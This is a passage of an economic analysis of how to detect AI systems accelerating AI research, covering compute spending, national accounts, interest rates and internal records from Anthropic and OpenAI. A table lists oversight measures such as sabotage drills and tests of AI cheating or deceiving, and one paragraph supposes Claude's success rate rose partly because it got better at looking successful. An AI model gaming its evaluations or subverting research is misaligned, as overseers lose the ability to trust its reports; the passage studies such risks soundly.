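A successful loop could lower or raise spending on compute, depending, as with research jobs, on the elasticity of demand. Spending could fall because better algorithms need less compute for the same result, but Matthew Barnett argued the opposite in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*.

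If efficiency doubles, the compute cost of a given amount of AI work halves. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, buyers want 2.8 times as much work (2^1.5) and spend 41% more on compute. If it is 0.5, they want only 1.4 times as much and spend 29% less. Better algorithms can also make new kinds of work possible, which adds demand beyond the effect of lower prices.

Experience so far suggests that efficiency gains lead to higher spending. A lab that can train last year's model for half the price will usually train a better model instead, because its rivals will. Algorithms have improved rapidly in recent years while the leading companies' compute bills have grown several-fold. But investors were also putting large sums into these companies, so the better algorithms did not necessarily cause the higher spending. Individual activities can still need less compute, as Chan and colleagues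 warn, and the final training run for GPT-5 may be an example.

Barnett's conclusion seems likely to hold for total spending while demand for AI remains far from satisfied. Even if it does, spending would not be a better test of the loop, because an algorithm invented by a person would affect it in the same way as one invented by an AI. The effect also makes it harder to tell whether an acceleration sustains itself. If better algorithms attract money for more chips, part of the later progress comes from those chips, and researchers would have to subtract that part before crediting the rest to the algorithms.

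### Disclosures that would make spending informative

The most useful disclosure would be a quarterly breakdown of compute by use that separates research agents from other internal use and from customer use. Companies should report it in computation or chip-hours as well as dollars, so that an expensive contract isn't mistaken for more research. The figures should also go back to 2023 or 2024, when AI gave researchers much less help, so that recent quarters can be compared with that period.

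Experiments also need to be divided by whether a person or an AI agent chose and launched them. In the *Compute Forecast* scenario, experiments use at least three times as much compute as the AI agents that run them, so without this division, most of the compute used by automated research would be counted with experiments run by people.

To calculate the capital share, analysts would need companies to publish research pay separately from other pay, and research compute separately from the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI can isolate staff costs at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, but not at Anthropic. If companies also published the date each model became available internally, analysts could check whether the use of research agents jumped soon afterwards or instead followed the delivery of new chips.

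Companies have reasons to keep figures on compute use private, since they reveal how much compute a company has and how productive its research is. Many leading developers stopped disclosing the compute used for pre-training in 2024. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of both measures, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Publishing only totals would protect individual companies but could hide a feedback loop at one of them.

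In the meantime, outsiders can piece together estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents a tool, launched in September, that estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and running models. Suppliers' filings can help outsiders estimate total spending. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports that SpaceX's prospectus lists a cloud contract with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month, whereas Anthropic's larger deals with Google and Amazon appear in those companies' filings only as part of bigger sums. Even when a filing shows how much an AI company pays, only that company knows how much of the compute its research agents used.

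## National output statistics and interest rates

Economists were looking for an AI-driven surge in growth well before AI could do research. Most of their tests use national accounts, which governments publish regularly, so anyone can repeat the tests. But the accounts cover the whole economy, while a feedback loop would start inside a few companies. Interest rates could respond sooner because bond investors act on their expectations, though economists disagree about whether AI should raise or lower rates.

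### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, proposed six tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defined a singularity as economic growth that keeps speeding up as improvements in computing spread, and treated it as arriving in the year growth passes 20%.

Cheap computing doesn't guarantee fast growth, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. In Nordhaus's model, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs. If it is below 1, the scarce inputs hold growth back, and further gains in computing eventually stop mattering. If it is above 1, companies keep shifting towards computing, which is itself produced with computing, and growth accelerates. In one simulation with constant labour, capital that became 10% more productive each year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth exploded after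 about 70 years.

Each test checks for something that should happen as a singularity approaches. The results below come from Nordhaus's 2017 draft, which used American data up to about 2015.

| Test | Reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Otherwise scarce labour limits growth | Ambiguous: estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | Faster productivity growth is the main prediction | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
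| Capital's share of income is rising | Machines replace labour in production | Positive, but about 100 years away |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Information capital, such as computers and software, accumulates rapidly | Negative: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Companies buy more of the capital that improves fastest | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
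| Official statistics are missing more and more productivity growth | Poor measurement could hide an acceleration | Negative: industries outside information technology showed no broad surge |

Nordhaus got the distant dates by extending past trends. Capital's share of income had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that rate it would reach 80%, the level at which growth passes 20% in his simulation, around 2100. He called such projections "primitive", and they are especially weak here because a singularity is by definition a break from steady trends. The positive results can also be explained in other ways, since some economists attribute much of the rise in capital's share to housing or mismeasurement.

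### The Stanford Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, also known as the Transformation Tracker, updates Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital every month. The lab dropped his elasticity test because timely, consistent estimates are hard to get. Regular estimates of unmeasured productivity growth are also hard to find, although the lab plans to add some.

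The paper dropped the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move either way. It would rise if companies installed a lot of machinery before output responded, and fall if each machine later produced more and more.

The lab then added other measures to make twelve series. Its ratings on 1 July 2026 were:

| Evidence of transformation | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private business assets |
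| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output; growth in labour productivity (output per hour); growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain); growth in primary energy consumption; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

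The lab found no decisive evidence of a transformation. Output growth was around its historical average, and neither productivity series had departed from recent levels.

To rate a series, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows for the tendency of one unusual reading to follow another. It then simulates thousands of paths the series could have taken after 2019 if its underlying level had stayed where the trend stood in 2010. The lab counts an actual one-year average at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations as mild evidence of a transformation, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence. It counts an average at or below the 20th percentile as evidence against a transformation.

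Even if all twelve series had stayed around their 2010 levels, about 2.4 of them should reach the 80th percentile by chance, and 0.6 the 95th. The actual numbers are higher, at six and two, but the series overlap. Three of them measure the share of computing or software in business assets, so one investment boom could raise all three.

The 2010 baseline also makes high ratings easier to reach for any series that was already rising. For example, a share that has risen by 0.3 percentage points a year since 2010 would be 4.8 points above the baseline in 2026, but 3.6 of those points would have come by 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. The series could be rated strong without any change in its trend. This seems to apply to both series rated strong, since the lab notes that each is continuing a historical upward trend.

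The lab chose this baseline because, if it had extended the old trends, a falling series could have counted as evidence merely by levelling off. The lab also treats the persistence of a trend as evidence. That is reasonable when testing whether the economy is moving towards automation over decades, but a feedback loop in AI research would be only a few years old, so a change in the trend since about 2023 would be more informative.

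A small movement can change the rating of a series near a cut-off. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates "neutral" in its June version and "mild" in its July version, but its written comment on them stayed the same.

The energy readings are also hard to interpret. Growth in electricity generation has picked up slightly, as one would expect if data centres were multiplying, but growth in total energy consumption has not. The lab expects rapid automation to need a lot of energy even if computers become much more efficient. But Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. Research agents also use too little of the world's compute for an increase in automated research to show up in national electricity generation.

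### Capital's share along the supply chain

The tracker's most original measure is the network-adjusted capital share, the share of spending on a product that goes to capital rather than labour across its whole supply chain.

Suppose a manufacturer sells a server for $100. It pays $60 for parts and $20 in wages, and the remaining $20 goes to the owners of its buildings and machines. Capital therefore receives half of the $40 the manufacturer adds. But if the parts supplier pays $45 of its $60 to workers and $15 to capital, capital receives only $35 of the $100, a network-adjusted share of 35%. A company can fully automate its own factory and still have a low share if people make its parts.

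A share of 100% would mean that no stage of production needed paid human work. Machines could then make more machines, including all the parts, and growth in that industry would no longer depend on the number of workers. The lab tracks the share in electronics manufacturing, which is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry, which is below its peak from earlier this century.

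This is fairly good evidence that the physical economy is nowhere near reproducing itself without people. It is much weaker evidence about AI research, because better algorithms can speed up progress on existing chips even if people still build every server. A rise in the electronics share would not necessarily indicate automation, since a chip shortage could also cause one by increasing manufacturers' profits.

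### Why national output would miss an early loop

The leading AI companies are still small compared with the American economy. According to its filings, Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate. The United States produces a little over $30 trillion a year, so Anthropic's revenue is equivalent to about 0.2% of national output.

OpenAI took in about $6 billion between August and December 2025, or roughly $14 billion a year. Suppose that its revenue has since quadrupled. The two companies together would then earn about $126 billion a year, or 0.4% of output. If a feedback loop added an extra 25% to their revenue in one year, national growth would rise by

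0.4% × 0.25 = 0.1 percentage points

Growth might be 2.1% instead of 2.0%, a difference smaller than many routine revisions to the figures. Even that difference is probably too large, because national output counts a company's revenue only after subtracting what it buys from others. An early loop might also add nothing to revenue for months while the company tests the resulting model and prepares it for sale.

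The calculation leaves out what customers gain from better AI, which could be worth far more than they pay for it. But those gains depend on how quickly other businesses adopt AI, so they would appear later. AI companies' demand for data centres also affects output, but that construction would appear in the national accounts whether people or AI did the research.

The accounts also measure research poorly. Statisticians value the research a company does for itself largely by what it costs. If AI doubled the discoveries from a $1 billion research programme, recorded investment would still be about $1 billion, and if AI halved the cost of the same discoveries, recorded investment could fall. The tracker's strong rating for software and research assets therefore reflects how much companies have spent, and an automated lab could improve its algorithms much faster without changing that rating.

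### Whether broad automation would come first

National statistics would be more useful if AI transformed ordinary work before it transformed research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett predict that AI will transform ordinary work first.

Erdil and Barnett first argue that research contributes little to growth. Output per hour in the United States grew about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Official estimates attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private research, and Erdil and Barnett add a similar amount for public research. Research therefore accounts for about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more capital, and most of the rest came from other sources, such as better management and learning on the job.

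Employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett estimate that a 1% increase in labour raises output about five times as much as a 1% increase in research. A company selling AI would therefore have a much larger market in ordinary work than in research. Much of the benefit of research also goes to others rather than the company that pays for it, which further weakens the incentive to use AI for research.

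Erdil and Barnett argue that even if research caused all the growth in total factor productivity, a 1% increase in research would still have only about half the effect of a 1% increase in labour. This is their reply to the objection that these figures understate the contribution of research because its benefits are hard to trace.

They also expect disruptive waves of automation across the economy before AI takes over research. They judged that only six of 14 tasks done by medical scientists need abstract reasoning alone. The others involve handling samples, using equipment or managing long projects, and an AI that could do all 14 could probably do most other jobs too.

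If they are right, productivity growth and capital's share of income should rise noticeably before research is fully automated. The neutral productivity readings would then be decent evidence that full automation is not close. But medical science is a poor guide to AI research, which is mostly done on computers and involves a lot of programming. METR's October assessment of Anthropic is some evidence for the opposite order, since it found that AI had probably sped up research at a time when national productivity growth looked normal.

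Erdil and Barnett expect compute to limit how far AI research could accelerate on its own. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. They calculate that if the elasticity between researchers and compute were the same, a software loop would fizzle out before making algorithms ten times as efficient. But direct estimates for AI companies range from about zero to 2.58, so the manufacturing figure may not apply to them. Even a loop that fizzled out after a fivefold gain in efficiency would be a large change for an AI company, but it might not affect national productivity.

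### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

Financial markets could in principle give an earlier warning. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to make people much richer or to kill them.

People who expect to be rich have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who expect to die also have less reason to save. In both cases lenders demand a higher return. The simplest version of the argument is an equation called the Ramsey rule:

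r = ρ + g ÷ σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption. Impatience and the risk of extinction raise ρ (rho), and σ (sigma) measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% implies a real rate of 2%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as growth of 30%, which implies a real rate of 31%.

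Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. Extinction would make shares worthless, and the company that builds the AI might be privately owned or have to give up its profits. Higher interest rates would also reduce the present value of future profits, so share prices could fall even if expected profits rose.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and professional forecasts covering up to 89 countries. In the bond data, an extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a ten-year real rate about 0.6 percentage points higher. But expected growth explained at most 27% of the variation in rates and at most 10% of the variation in rate changes. Chow and colleagues argue that growth of 30% would outweigh the other influences on rates.

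That may be true when investors are nearly certain of explosive growth, but not when they see only a small chance of it. Suppose they see a 10% chance that growth will jump to 30% for the last two of the next ten years. With the same values for ρ and σ, the ten-year rate rises only from 2% to about 2.45%. Many ordinary events can move rates that much.

Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023, when 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Markets could be wrong, because few bond investors have expert knowledge of AI, and a trader who expects rates to rise in ten years may lose money for years before being proved right.

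Risk also affects interest rates, because people save more when the future is uncertain. In a fuller version of the equation, a higher variance of growth lowers the rate. Suppose news about AI raises expected growth from 1% to 3%, which adds two points to the rate. If the same news also raises the standard deviation of growth to 20 percentage points, the extra saving lowers the rate by about two points. Rates could therefore stay the same even if investors expect much faster growth.

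### How bond markets have reacted to AI

Real interest rates have risen. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) estimate that America's natural rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. The natural rate is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Economists usually attribute the rise to expectations of AI-driven growth or of heavier government borrowing, which raises rates because the government competes with other borrowers for savings.

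To separate these explanations, Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in four bond-market estimates of the natural rate during three-day windows around each kind of news. News about government budgets accounted for about 20% of the rise, a figure they consider generous. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI model releases. Meetings of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, explained none of the rise. The sample is short and some of the dates may be wrong, but the results give little reason to attribute higher rates to AI. They also cast doubt on the tracker's mild rating for interest rates, which depends on higher rates being a sign of transformation.

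Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, also found that yields on American government bonds fell around the release of major AI models. They studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released one. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. The declines were statistically significant only for the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expected general AI sooner. Investors seem to react to AI progress, but in the opposite direction to the one the Ramsey rule predicts.

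Taken literally, the standard model implies that each release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, this would cut expected growth by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations. AI might enrich shareholders while buyers of safe bonds become poorer or more worried. Wealthy investors might save most of their gains and put some into bonds. Faster growth might also make government debt safer, although the price of insurance against an American default barely moved around the releases.

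Economic theory allows for AI to either raise or lower interest rates. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. His earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), modelled households competing to build up wealth before AI arrived and found that this could push rates up well before any breakthrough. Central bankers also disagree. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, expects investment in AI to raise the natural rate, while Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, has argued that AI will hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates.

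The estimated effect of AI news on yields also depends on which events are included. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical release of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download. Once he included these releases, the total effect of AI news was hard to distinguish from zero. By contrast, Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, infer from technology companies' spending on AI that they expect high growth, though with great uncertainty.

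Interest rates are a weak indicator of a feedback loop, even though they can move early. Government borrowing could raise them and greater inequality could lower them, and investors usually cannot see how much research AI does inside a company. A more specific test would examine bond yields when companies reveal something new about automated research. Anthropic's announcement on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold is an obvious candidate, but researchers would need many such announcements to separate their effect from that of other news on the same days.

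## Records and staff surveys from inside AI companies

Outsiders have to infer the state of AI research from payrolls, chip orders and markets, but AI companies' own systems can record who wrote each piece of code, how long each agent ran and when a person had to step in. Anthropic and OpenAI published some of these records in 2026. The records show fairly clearly how much work AI does, but using them to estimate how much faster research has become requires several assumptions.

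### Fourteen measures of automation

Chan and colleagues recommend the headcount and spending measures as part of a set of fourteen. Some track how much research AI does or how fast AI improves. Others track oversight, meaning how well people understand the research and can correct it.

| Measure | What it records | Timing relative to the pace of AI progress | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on AI research tasks | How well AI does the tasks alone | Leads | High |
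| Comparisons with people | How AI, people and mixed teams do on the same tasks | Leads | Moderate |
| Sabotage drills | How often safeguards catch an AI told to subvert research | Tracks oversight | Low to moderate |
| Misalignment tests | Whether AI cheats, deceives or sabotages in tests | Tracks oversight | High |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Moves with it | Moderate to high |
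| Staff surveys | How researchers use AI and how much they think it helps | Could lead | High |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Could lead | Low to moderate |
| Researcher time | Hours spent on each kind of work | Could lead | Moderate |
| Defects in AI's work | Share of AI's code and analysis with errors | Tracks oversight | Low to moderate |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Tracks oversight | Low to moderate |
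| Headcount and performance | Number of researchers and the spread of their results | Lags | Moderate to high |
| Compute use | Division of compute among activities | Could lead | Moderate to high |
| Capital share | Compute as a share of research spending | Could lead, but ambiguous | High |
| Permission lists | What AI may do, and with what approval | Could lead | Moderate to high |

Chan and colleagues call test performance a leading indicator and warn that many of the other measures lag, because they record automation that has already happened. But such a measure can still change before the pace of AI progress does. If researchers hand most of their experiments to AI in March, their time records will change in March, while the better model that results may not appear until autumn.

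How researchers spend their time is one of the more promising measures. Software would track what is on a researcher's screen, and an AI model would sort it into activities such as writing code, designing experiments or reviewing AI's output. If researchers spent less time doing the work and more time directing and checking AI, Chan and colleagues would consider that strong evidence of automation. The software would not capture ideas that researchers have away from their screens, such as on a walk, or measure whether an hour of reviewing was harder than an hour of coding. New company priorities could also change how researchers spend their time without any automation.

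A permission list sets out which actions AI systems may take, such as changing the code that runs a product, starting a training run or releasing a model, and how much human approval each one needs. Any company that uses research agents already has to make these decisions, so it would only have to write them down. Letting AI start large training runs without approval would suggest that the company trusts the AI's judgement. But the list only describes the rules, and if staff approve every request without reading it, AI has more freedom in practice than the list implies.

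All of these measures could miss the most important change. Chan and colleagues warn that AI might do nearly all research tasks while one remaining task, such as setting the direction of research, still limits the pace of progress. Automating that last task could greatly speed up progress but hardly change the measures.

Suppose research consists of 20 kinds of task, and AI does 19 of them in almost no time. People still do the last one, which used to take half their time, so research is at most twice as fast as it was without AI. If AI then learns to do the last task ten times as fast as people, the share of tasks it does rises only from 95% to 100%, but research becomes up to 20 times as fast as it was without AI.

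### Anthropic's code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably a slight underestimate for the main codebase, because Anthropic cannot trace all of Claude's code, and some of the rest came from other software. Chan and colleagues cite 50% for new code at Google, but the companies may not count in the same way.

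This measure cannot go above 100%, so it can show little further change, but output per person has no such limit. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise when Claude could run code itself, and rose faster once models could work alone for longer.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. Without Claude the errors would probably have stayed, so the fixes didn't save Anthropic four years of research.

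Session records show that Claude has also become more reliable. Its success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session succeeded, so the rate could also have risen because Claude got better at looking successful.

Choosing what to do next is closer to the bottleneck task that Chan and colleagues worry about. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had several models suggest a next step. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, above the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the figure was 64%. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the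 time.

People at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, which limits how much the extra code can speed up research.

### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI measures how long its agents work, and by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. That is 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, which is possible because several agents can run at once. Before June, the agents worked fewer total hours than the human staff.

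The figure measures how long agents work rather than what they produce. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday, and a faster agent that finishes an eight-hour job in four hours adds only half of one. The trend is more informative than the level, but even a steep rise could mean that agents had become cheap enough for people to use them wastefully.

Use per person has grown quickly too. The median user in OpenAI's research department used agents 56 times as much in June 2026 as in November 2025. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. The heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000 worth a day.

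Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, noticed that most of the rise to $600 came after late July. His best guess is that employees had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, researchers greatly increased their use of agents within weeks of getting a better model, as they would if it were much more useful for research. OpenAI could settle whether his guess is right by publishing the date employees gained access.

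OpenAI also recorded more experiments per researcher in August than in any other month since records began in January 2025. The company notes that its compute had grown a lot too, so AI may not account for all of the increase. Attendance fell at the office hours some teams held to help researchers fix failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

Most of the agents' work was still well below the level of setting research directions. OpenAI sorted their output into six stages of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and found that use had grown at every stage since January. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. But a research plan can be a page long, while the code to carry it out may run to thousands of lines, so planning would be a small part of the output even if agents did all of it. Agents could therefore take over planning,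 the last bottleneck, with little change in these measures.

People also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. A fall in that rate would be better evidence of automation than another rise in the agents' running time.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried in July 2026 to work out how much more research Anthropic's staff were achieving, given that they produced eight times as much code. He stressed that others at METR disagree with him. His simplest model treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussion:

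research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

The exponent β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable. He then assumes that AI speeds up only the coding, so the amount of other work stays the same:

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83

The uplift is much less than eightfold because code is only one part of research, and additional code adds less when the other work does not keep up.

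This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between code and other work. (This is a different quantity from the elasticity between researchers and compute.) Nobody knows the true value, so Kwa repeated the calculation with a more general formula. If σ is the elasticity, g is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding, and U is the uplift, then

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

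Outsiders can't observe g, but they know that code output rose eightfold. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, then

8 = g^σ ÷ U^(σ − 1)

Together, the two equations give the uplift for each elasticity.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
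| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift time from coding to other work, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for code output to rise eightfold. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough to explain the extra code.

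The result is partly a coincidence, because the estimated uplift is least sensitive to the elasticity when code output has risen by a factor of e² (about 7.4), which is close to Anthropic's figure. With a twentyfold rise in code, changing the elasticity by 0.5 would change the estimated uplift by roughly 20%. The method will therefore become less reliable if code output keeps growing.

Time records could help estimate the elasticity. Kwa's calculation implies that Anthropic's researchers now spend 17% of their time coding if the elasticity is 0.5, and 83% if it is 2. Even a rough measurement of coding time could distinguish between these two values.

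### From researcher uplift to the pace of progress

Because progress also depends on compute for experiments, Kwa converts the uplift with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed it in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

research speed = researcher uplift^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, the speedup is 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. That range gives a speedup of 1.4 to 2.1, so the labour exponent adds far more uncertainty than the elasticity between code and other work.

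OpenAI's records offer a hint that compute does limit research. In August the company restricted work on its newest models for security reasons, and in the following week those models' share of the chips used for one type of training fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved other models onto those chips, making up about 85% of the drop. This suggests the researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting for compute.

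Kwa compares the 1.77 with Anthropic's statement, in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that AI's effect was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. But overall progress also comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly affect. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to research and one-third to training compute. The overall research speedup is then

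2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3 = 1.51

The eightfold figure also comes from the second quarter, and Anthropic made its statement at the start of that quarter. Kwa puts the rise in code at 5.8-fold for the first quarter, which by the same steps gives an overall speedup of about 1.4. The code records therefore don't conflict with Anthropic's statement.

Anthropic estimated in its system card that a doubling would require researchers to get roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which would be about fortyfold if it meant the figure from its staff survey. Greenblatt's formula requires only a 5.3-fold uplift, and he understands that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require about eightfold. Anthropic hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't tell whether it had information they didn't or overestimated the uplift needed.

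### Verbose, trivial and enjoyable code

The most obvious objection to Kwa's estimate is that AI uses more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 randomised trial, developers who could use AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task. Kwa uses a middle value of 1.83, which would reduce Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold.

AI may also speed up routine code more than code that must be correct. Adjusting for that alone lowers the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66, and adjusting for verbosity as well lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that verbosity matters much more than this. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times its old level, so the later rise to eight times can't come mainly from replacing concise human code with wordy AI code.

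Researchers may also produce things they barely need. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page to follow long agent runs and reworking a project's entire statistical method for a single check. If half of Anthropic's extra code were worthless, the useful amount would have risen 4.5-fold, and the simple formula would give an uplift of 2.1.

His calculation also assumes that researchers spend their time on whatever most advances the research, but many people find coding with AI fun and may do more of it than is useful. This problem could grow as the tools improve, whereas verbosity is more likely to stay roughly constant.

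The estimate may also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also speeds up the rest of the work by 30%, the uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's own central estimate, for coding agents alone, is about 2.5.

### Researchers' own estimates

A more direct method is to ask the researchers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 staff on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded some trivial work. Anthropic still expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

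Earlier surveys were much smaller. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, heavy users at Anthropic reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, according to a thread reposted by the LessWrong user wunan. Fewer than 20 people took part. The two surveys asked different groups of people, so the rise from 2 to 4 in four months may partly reflect who was asked.

METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and the framing may have influenced the answers.

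Greenblatt doubts that the fourfold figure means what it appears to. If AI were as useful as making every employee four times as fast at everything, he would expect full automation of coding in about 1.3 years instead of four years. In April he guessed that the uplift was about 1.55, and he suspected that well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

METR's own survey suggests how such a gap could arise. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 engineers, academics, founders and other technical workers how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was three times as long. METR also asked how much more valuable their work was because of AI, and the median answers to three versions of this question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

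The answers differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but without AI they would have skipped it and lost very little. If Anthropic's staff were mostly thinking of speed, and the same ratio applied to them, their fourfold estimate would correspond to an uplift in value of about 1.9 to 2.7, which is close to the estimates from code.

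Even the answers about value may be too high. In METR's 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by 40 percentage points. METR's own employees, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the new survey. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two of the questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

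The sample was not representative either, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value rather than speed, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity, who may have a more realistic view than the researchers. In spring 2026 the median respondent expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. Repeating the survey with the same people would show whether their forecasts come true.

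The table converts these estimates into an overall research speedup with Greenblatt's central values.

| Basis for the estimate | Researcher uplift | Research speed | Overall research speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff survey, at face value | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Eightfold code, at face value | 2.83 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Code adjusted for verbosity and routine work | 1.84–2.08 | 1.4–1.5 | 1.3 |
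| Greenblatt's guess in April 2026 | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

None of the estimates is high enough to mean that AI had doubled the pace of overall progress. Even if Anthropic's staff were right about the fourfold uplift, the company could say without contradiction that its overall progress had not doubled. The disagreement is over whether AI was speeding up progress by 20% or 80% in spring 2026.

### A forecast that rests on one company

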